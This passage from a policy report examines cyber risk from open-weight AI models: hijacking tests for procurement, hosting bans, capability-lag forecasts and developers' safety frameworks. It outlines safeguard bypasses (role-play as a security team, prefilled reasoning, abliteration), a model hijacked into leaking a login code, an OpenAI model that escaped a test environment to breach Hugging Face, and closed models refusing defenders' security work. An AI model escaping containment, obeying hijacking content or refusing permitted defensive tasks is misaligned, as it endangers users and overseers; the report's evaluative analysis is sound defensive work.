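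The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It still has terms on origin and foreign control, but contractors don't have to pass them on to subcontractors for fully open models, whose code and training data are public. Open-weight models don't get this exemption, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, which they can't do when they have only the weights.

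The clause also lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend the model's use at any time. If a change to the model significantly weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, the contractor must tell the government within seven days.

### How a rule based on testing could work

Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant to read e-mail from the public and send replies. The main danger is hijacking, so the agency could accept only a model that attackers hijack in less than 5% of test scenarios. The same limit would apply to American and Chinese models, open and closed.

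The agency would then have to decide how much testing is enough. If a model completes 60 independent scenarios without being hijacked, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because a model with a 5% rate would get through all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). DeepSeek's R1, which tried to send an attacker a login code in 37% of CAISI's tests, would have almost no chance of passing.

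A short test would also reject many acceptable models. A model with a true hijacking rate of 4% is within the 5% limit, but it would get through 60 scenarios without being hijacked only about 9% of the time. To pass that model 80% of the time and still fail a model at the limit 95% of the time, the agency would need about 2,700 scenarios. An automated system can run that many, but CAISI or the agency would first have to write a wide enough variety of them.

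CAISI's work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that the choice of attacks matters as much as the number of scenarios. The agency should therefore include attacks tailored to the model and keep some of them secret so that developers can't train for them. It should also test the complete assistant, with its filters and tools, because a good filter might make a weak model safe enough for the job.

Updates are easier to manage with an open-weight model because the agency can record the fingerprint of the file it tested and approve only that file. A new version or a change to the filters or tools would need a new test. The agency should also repeat the test every few months even if nothing has changed, because attackers will have found new methods.

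A derivative has a different fingerprint, so it would need its own test, whatever the result for the original. Testing each derivative is fairer than banning every descendant of a Chinese model, but it takes more work. An agency that buys hundreds of products might test only those that read outside messages or handle sensitive data.

A rule like this has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. If a supplier claimed that the agency had rejected its product arbitrarily, the agency could point to a published limit and a test that others can repeat. The rule would not protect against a backdoor, so an agency with secret data could sensibly use both kinds of rule.

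### Who a hosting ban would stop

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, wherever they come from. Tony Peng objects that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that governments still outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. He thinks even attackers would need a platform or cloud service that US law can reach.

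Peng's objection is weak if the aim is to protect businesses from their own AI models. A legitimate company that lets an easily hijacked model handle customers' accounts is who the ban is meant to stop. MacCarthy is probably right that very few such companies would look for an illegal model on the dark web when they could buy a legal one. But a total ban would also stop harmless uses, such as summarising public documents, so a rule restricting only particular uses would give businesses the same protection while leaving harmless uses legal.

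A hosting ban might also deter criminals with little money or skill. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 753 gigabytes, so storing its weights alone needs ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who can't afford these has to rent them or use a hosted version. American cloud companies could easily stop offering the model. They would find it much harder to stop customers from renting machines and loading the weights themselves, unless they inspected what customers ran. Criminals could also use a foreign host or a smaller model.

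A US hosting ban would hardly affect well-funded attackers. MacCarthy's comparison with guns fails here because a gun dealer has to obtain another gun for each buyer, while one leaked copy of a model can supply any number of people at almost no cost. The House committees cite public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The ban would have affected that attacker only if they had relied on an American service.

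MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore companies and servers. He proposes cooperation with China and thinks the US would have more leverage if every developer had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market. Such a requirement might persuade a developer not to publish a dangerous model, but it can't recall one that is already public.

Waiting for test results would also make a ban less effective. If the government had waited for CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 before banning the model, attackers would have had nearly three weeks to download it legally. Acting on a faster test could mean relying on a wrong score. The first result from Japan was faulty, and under a ban on models that score above 50% on ExploitBench, it would have left GLM-5.3 legal.

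A ban on models that are good at hacking would hurt defenders the most. Uren cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the company was hacked as a reason not to ban such models outright. A law could exempt security teams, but a small company that had just been attacked might not have time to apply for an exemption.

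## Can it give defenders time to prepare?

Purchasing rules and hosting bans can't take a model away from an attacker who already has a copy. Defenders can still repair software and strengthen their networks before a more dangerous model arrives, if they know roughly when to expect it. They can estimate this from closed models. If open-weight models reach each level of hacking skill about five months after closed ones, and a closed model can build browser exploits in April, then anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same in September. Defenders with access to the best closed models can spend those months using them to look for flaws in their own software, which is one reason UK AISI measures the gap.

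Testing a model after its release can't delay that release, but it adds a measurement of the capability lag, which can improve the forecast for the next model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the lag, a tester gives the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older closed ones. The tester then finds the first closed model that did equally well and counts the months between the two releases.

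UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months.

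DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. Its lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That figure depends heavily on CAISI's choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on public science questions but fell well behind it on the two tests with secret tasks. Using mainly public tests would have produced a much shorter lag. Outsiders can't check the secret tests, but a model can't have memorised the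 answers, so CAISI's longer figure may better reflect how V4 Pro handles unfamiliar work. It is a poor measure of the lag in hacking ability because it also covers mathematics, science and ordinary programming.

Epoch AI also measures overall capability and gets half that figure. On its index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. Eight points can therefore equal four months or eight, depending on which closed models' release dates the tester uses to convert points into months.

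One study measured hacking skill in human working time. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long people would need for a new set of 291 tasks, and the researchers worked out the length of task that each model could complete half the time. That length was 3.2 hours for the best models. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind them, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reposted on 4o4-ai.

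The two estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags in hacking seem to conflict. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's estimate is 6 to 7 months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate, with GLM-5.3 at 160 points on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

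Epoch AI counted back from October, when it published the comparison. Counting from late August, when Z.ai released the weights, gives about four to six months, much closer to CAISI's figure. Counting from the publication date measures how far behind the best open-weight model is on that date, and this gap grows every day until a better one appears. The time from release to release is the better measure of how long defenders have after a new closed model comes out.

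The general lag may have shortened since then. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind.

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Abilities covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6–10 months |
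| Study on 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, via Blanco | GLM-5.3 | hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, via Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months, counted from October |
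| Epoch AI | the best since January 2026 | overall | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | overall | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag in hacking since the start of 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months. They agree closely enough for planning, but the lag may change. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, as the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model would learn little about building exploits from such answers. If that explanation is right, a developer could shorten the lag by training directly on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

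An estimate in months also leaves out price. UK AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, $1,000 pays for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with V4 Pro. The price gap is probably smaller on harder tasks, because the cheaper models may need many more attempts. UK AISI also used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ. Even so, an attacker who wants to try thousands of weakly protected targets may prefer the cheap model to the best one.

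### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model with comparable skill at building exploits.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Mythos Preview | Days before or after GLM-5.3's weights |
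|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | 143 before |
| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 | 107 | 36 before |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 | 14 before |
| about August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 | 0 |
| September 17 | CAISI reports on GLM-5.3 | 163 | 20 after |
| September 29 | Anthropic reports on GLM-5.3 | 175 | 32 after |

Adding UK AISI's 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months to the April date would have given a forecast of an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early October 2026 and early February 2027. GLM-5.3 arrived about 40 days before that period. The range UK AISI published in July gives early August to early November, which includes the actual date, so the tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had improved the forecast. Using CAISI's eight-month lag for overall capability would have given a forecast of December.

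One correct forecast may be luck. UK AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 also scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165, so the lag before an open-weight model fully matches Mythos Preview is probably a little longer than 143 days.

The July estimate came only about five weeks before the weights were released. Defenders had an earlier warning, though. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say the company already expected in April that the ability would spread to many other models. Measuring the lag could give defenders a range of months instead of "eventually", which is more useful for scheduling repairs and requesting a budget.

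On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that in their joint test, Kimi K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. That result could easily have misled defenders into thinking that open-weight models were still far from building complete exploits, but GLM-5.3's weights were public 36 days later. The test was right about Kimi K3, but a forecast based on the lag between closed and open-weight models was a better guide to the next model, because it took into account what closed models could already do.

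Z.ai's announcement on August 14 gave two weeks' notice, which probably helped defenders more than the safeguards the company worked on in that time. Blanco reports that Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards in 64% of attempts by posing as a security team on an exercise, and in 92% by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. They also used abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals. It worked every time, cost about $4,400 in computing and left the model almost as capable. Other developers published abliterated versions within days of the release.

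CAISI's report on September 17 therefore gave no advance notice of GLM-5.3. It did confirm Z.ai's claims, and because CAISI has no model to sell, the report may have persuaded organisations that distrusted Z.ai. An organisation that waited for the report lost the 34 days between the announcement and its publication. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited CAISI's finding when they warned that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

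Defenders can also use the result to estimate when the next threat will arrive. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released by October 23, score 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match them by late May 2027. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so defenders should not plan around the exact date.

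### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone then has to confirm each flaw and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers have to write and test a fix, and users have to install it.

The total of 10,000 is only the number of flaws discovered. It does not measure how many had a fix by the time GLM-5.3 became public, or how many users had installed one.

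Which flaws get fixed matters more than how many, since one serious hole in a widely used program can be worse than a hundred minor ones. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, an earlier or more accurate forecast will not help much unless the maintainers also get more staff or better tools for writing fixes.

GLM-5.3 can search for the same kinds of flaws. In a trial by Anthropic, a security expert gave the model less than an hour of attention over a day of work. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, Blanco reports. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

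Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which used them to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Maintainers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as find flaws sooner. Exploits for flaws that are already public can cost even less. Anthropic paid $20.40 for one, according to Blanco.

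Lawfare published an argument that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and should concentrate on securing government and private systems because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells security services, wants to put critical infrastructure on a "binding readiness clock" (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026).

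Regulators could use an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones to set a deadline for defenders. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, a regulator could give power companies and hospitals four months, the short end of the current range, to install outstanding updates and separate their most important systems from the internet. If an open-weight model with that skill took seven months to arrive, they would have finished three months early, which is much less harmful than finishing late.

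### Which models attackers have used

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued on October 6, 2026, that little had visibly changed in the month or more since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He thought that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. According to Blanco, he also noted that public evidence linked most known AI attacks to closed models.

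More reports of hacks followed, along with "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software. In a second article on October 30, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handles software, at considerable expense. Disclosures are an ambiguous measure of harm, because many come from defenders finding and repairing flaws.

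The best-documented incidents involve different models, and none of them is known to involve GLM-5.3.

- The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, which Booz Allen describes as almost entirely the work of AI, used Anthropic's closed model Claude.

- The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a closed OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. No criminal directed it.

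- In mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen names neither the country nor the model in its introduction. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights.

- The attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source tool for security testing, powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites. This is the clearest case involving an open-weight developer. But such a tool can also send its requests to DeepSeek's own service, so the case does not prove that the attacker needed a downloaded copy.

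The public record probably understates the misuse of open-weight models. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer can find the prompts on its own servers and publish a report, as Anthropic did. Only the user sees the prompts to a private copy of an open-weight model. Even if attackers used both kinds equally, closed models would appear in more of the known cases. Lambert's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe has happened, but a much weaker guide to how often criminals use open-weight models for ordinary attacks.

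Ordinary attacks may not need the most skilled model. In April, Chmura predicted more attacks on known flaws that users had not yet patched. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that there was no sign of greater use of zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. Opportunistic criminals could still make plenty of money from years-old flaws. Installing updates promptly would stop many such attacks, and UK AISI noted in July that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private model at the level of GLM-5.2 could already change much of cybercrime. A criminal could supervise a team of AI agents as they broke into a network and spread through it, without needing a model that excelled at any one step.

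If Saxe is right, defenders were wrong to wait for an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview. The South Korean attacker used a DeepSeek model when GLM-5.3 was already available, which suggests that the attack didn't require the most skilled open-weight model. Testing whether a model can complete an attack on a weakly defended network, and at what cost, is probably a better guide to this kind of crime than testing how well it builds browser exploits. Governments can also learn about such crime by testing older and cheaper models, which testers tend to drop when a better one comes out.

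### Biological misuse

None of these estimates applies to biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. It measured how often the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that described a method that would fail could therefore score the same as one that described a method that would work. GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer than the American models, but that difference matters little once anyone can remove its refusal training.

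CAISI's science exams, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience, both include biology and come a little closer to measuring ability. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the closed models on GPQA-Diamond and was somewhat behind them on FrontierScience. But the scores also cover physics and chemistry, and a model that can answer exam questions may still be unable to help a beginner whose experiment keeps failing.

The most relevant test is still OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, which measured the model's biological skill after malicious fine-tuning and found it below that of o3. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since. To estimate how far a model such as GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models in biological skill, a government body would need to repeat the test on that model and on a series of older closed models. It could also give beginners harmless laboratory tasks and compare those who had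 the model's help with those who had only the internet.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is the main defence that such a result could strengthen. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would probably need to order pieces of its DNA. Before sending anything, a supplier can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This works the same way whichever model the customer used, and whether or not it had safeguards.

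Screening has gaps, because a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, split an order between several companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA. Closing these gaps would require new rules in many countries, which would probably take longer than the four to seven months defenders seem to get in cybersecurity. Vaccines and better disease monitoring can take even longer. Governments would therefore have to start preparing when a closed model first showed a dangerous biological skill, instead of waiting for a test to show that an open-weight model had matched it.

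## Does it change the thresholds that closed developers set for themselves?

When a closed model gains a new skill, defenders can treat it as a warning that anyone will soon be able to download a model with the same skill. The closed model's developer has to decide whether to keep guarding the skill in its own product, and may doubt that this is worthwhile if an open-weight model already has the skill or will in a few months.

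### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Leading developers make such decisions under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties a model's safeguards to what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in hacking if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets by itself.

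Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with cutoffs it chose in advance. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower tests, such as laboratory studies. If the model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI can't release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If it crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

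OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold before treating it as if it had. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first it treated as High in hacking, and it did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

Some thresholds also specify a baseline. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. These dates are fixed, so a new open-weight model can't raise either threshold, however capable it is.

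A developer who assesses marginal risk compares a new model with whatever people can already get, including the latest open-weight models, so the baseline changes as new models are released.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time without AI, 30% of the time with the best open-weight model, and 35% of the time with a new closed model without safeguards. The closed model raises their success rate by 25 percentage points compared with no AI, but by only 5 points compared with the open-weight model.

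The smaller figure also limits what the closed model's safeguards can achieve. Even if the safeguards worked perfectly, novices could turn to the open-weight model and succeed 30% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the safeguards would prevent 50 successes, compared with 250 if there were no open-weight model.

This assumes that every novice can use the open-weight model. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and a company that hosts them may filter requests. If only half of the novices got the model working and the rest had no AI, the average success rate across all the novices would be 20%, and the closed model's safeguards would prevent 150 successes. A developer that only compares the two models' test scores can therefore underestimate how many successes its safeguards still prevent.

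An error in testing the open-weight model can reverse a closed developer's decision about a safeguard. Suppose the developer will drop the safeguard if its model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points over the open-weight model. Novices succeed 35% of the time with the closed model and 30% with the open-weight model, so the developer drops it. But if the open-weight model had memorised some of the test answers, and novices would really succeed only 20% of the time with it, then the closed model adds 15 points and the developer should have kept the safeguard.

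A test can also make the open-weight model look too weak. If the tester uses a faulty harness, or doesn't train the model further as an attacker might, the tester could report 15% instead of 30%. The developer would then see a gap of 20 points and keep a safeguard that prevents much less harm than the developer thinks. The Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 had an error of this size.

Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. If 100 novices tried the task with each model, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the trial could not show that the closed model was more dangerous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, the developer would need nearly 1,400 novices in each group. About 40 in each group would be enough to detect the 25-point difference between the closed model and no AI.

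The choice of test can also change the conclusion. According to Z.ai's scores, GLM-5.3 matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but not at building exploits. OpenAI could conclude from the flaw-finding test that GPT-5.6 Sol adds nothing to what attackers can download, and from the exploit test that it adds a great deal.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

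OpenAI can easily be more protective than a developer that has published its weights, since almost any filter on a closed model would qualify. The condition about overall risk is much harder to meet, because OpenAI would need a good estimate of what people can do with the open-weight model.

CAISI or UK AISI could help provide that estimate. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both newer than GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably count as High if OpenAI were as cautious about it as about GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation to lower safeguards, whereas a reasonable doubt is enough to add them. Government reports would be more useful for this if they stated whether an open-weight model had reached companies' published thresholds.

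Other developers' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguards from the start, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from models other companies have already deployed when it first judges whether the planned safeguards are enough. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its major releases.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying this version's thresholds in September.

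Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The company dropped that commitment because it thought that if careful developers stopped and others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

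The current version of Anthropic's approach took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead when it believes the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the risk report.

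Anthropic therefore has to explain itself and get approval but, unlike OpenAI, it doesn't have to show that the overall risk won't rise. Its plans for known chemical and biological weapons, however, don't depend on competitors. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Under that plan, an open-weight model that was good at biology would not be a reason to turn the classifiers off. Anthropic can change the plan, though, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

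A test of an open-weight model could even make Anthropic's obligations stricter. The company has promised to delay development if three conditions hold: it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research; there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon; and it can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. A finding that open-weight models were far behind would be part of the evidence about competitors.

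The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific than either. It said the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it didn't list conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, included the comparison in the threshold. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would enable a catastrophe that existing tools could not. Under that rule, a dangerous open-weight model from another company could keep Meta's next model below the threshold.

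### What the companies have done

The best-documented use of an open-model baseline is OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new risk assessment, and testers should fine-tune the model if its weights will be public. The larger gpt-oss model can run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a laptop (Fortune, 2025), so many people could use them.

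After training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it, the company asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded in the model card that it would not, because existing open models came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the tests. The comparison was cautious because OpenAI had trained its own model for the task but used the other models' ordinary scores, and the same training would probably have improved those models too.

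OpenAI released the model partly because the altered version had stayed below the High threshold. The marginal-risk comparison was therefore an extra check, not a way to excuse a model that had failed the main test.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it defended Claude Fable 5 by comparing the model with Kimi K2.7, but it still tightened Fable 5's safeguards.

On August 17, 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models only months behind the frontier in hacking were already available, and that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. CAISI published its report on the model a month later, so Brockman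 could not have relied on it.

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and now required closer monitoring and stronger isolation of its models. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. On November 30, three months after GLM-5.3 became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

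However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June 2026. Axios gave no reason for the change, so the change is weak evidence that competition from open-weight models led OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

No company is known to have changed a threshold because of a government test of an open-weight model. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in 2026, one for new biological and chemical weapons and one for automated research. It said the first change better matched the threat it was worried about, and the second came from further discussion about how to define the threshold.

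### Small steps and a large total

A developer that relies on marginal risk can contribute to a large increase in danger even if each model appears to add only a little. For example, a rule might let a developer drop a safeguard if its model adds less than 10 percentage points to novices' success rate. Ten models in a row could each pass by adding 5 points, while together raising that rate from 10% to 60%.

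Closed and open-weight developers can also create a feedback loop. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House's science adviser alleged, weaker filters on Claude would give the next open-weight model better training data. That model would then raise the baseline and give Anthropic a stronger argument for weakening the filters again.

Companies may also copy each other's policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

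A fixed baseline prevents much of this. If developers had to report the added risk compared with both the tools of 2021 and the latest open-weight model, they would report a rise of 50 points as well as a rise of 5 for the tenth model in the example. The total could still rise, but the rise would be hard to overlook. Anthropic already promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

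Keeping every safeguard also has downsides. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who argued that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Sacks was mainly concerned about competitiveness, but defenders also lose when a closed model refuses to help them. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2 during its investigation. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports a similar experience, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing its software team's security requests. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems.

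Asked in July about Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, Brockman did not answer directly but said that "putting these tools in defenders’ hands is very important" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's solution has been to give its strongest hacking capabilities only to vetted defenders, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply, which is also a drawback of exemptions from a ban.

Sacks's argument is convincing for tasks that an open-weight model can do about as well and as cheaply. A filter that stops a company from scanning its own code for ordinary flaws does little to hinder an attacker who has GLM-5.2. But the argument doesn't cover everything a newer closed model can do. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. A developer could therefore relax its filters on tasks at that level and keep them on harder exploit-building, where its latest model is better. It could relax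 those filters too when a new test showed that open-weight models had caught up.

Developers have much less reason to relax their safeguards in biology. Few defenders need detailed help with making a pathogen, so a refusal usually hinders them little. The government reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also did not measure how much those models would help a novice in a laboratory. Without that measurement, a developer can't know whether its safeguards prevent 50 or 250 successes per 1,000 attempts.

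## Does it change how later models are released?

The developer of an open-weight model has to settle nearly all of its safeguards before it publishes the weights, whereas a closed developer can keep adjusting them after release. What outsiders find after an open-weight release therefore mostly helps with the developer's next model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. In between, CAISI and UK AISI both reported on GLM-5.2. Z.ai then held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, citing safety.

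### How a test of one model can affect the next

A bad test result can hurt a developer's reputation. Z.ai sells subscriptions to businesses, and some customers would leave if they read that strangers could easily hijack its model. But this probably puts little pressure on developers, since Chinese models stayed popular after CAISI criticised DeepSeek in 2025.

Lawmakers can also use test results as evidence, as two House committees did in November 2026 when they cited CAISI's work on GLM-5.3. Any law that followed could set conditions for future releases but could not recall GLM-5.3.

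Developers can reuse the testers' tools. CAISI has published its improved version of the hijacking test AgentDojo, and any developer can run it before releasing a model. Z.ai may have followed CAISI's example. It published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 but reported GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that CAISI had used in July. ExploitBench comes from a university, though, so Z.ai may have chosen it for other reasons.

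Tests of a released model show which safeguards still work once anyone can alter the weights. A developer can then stop relying on the ones that fail.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

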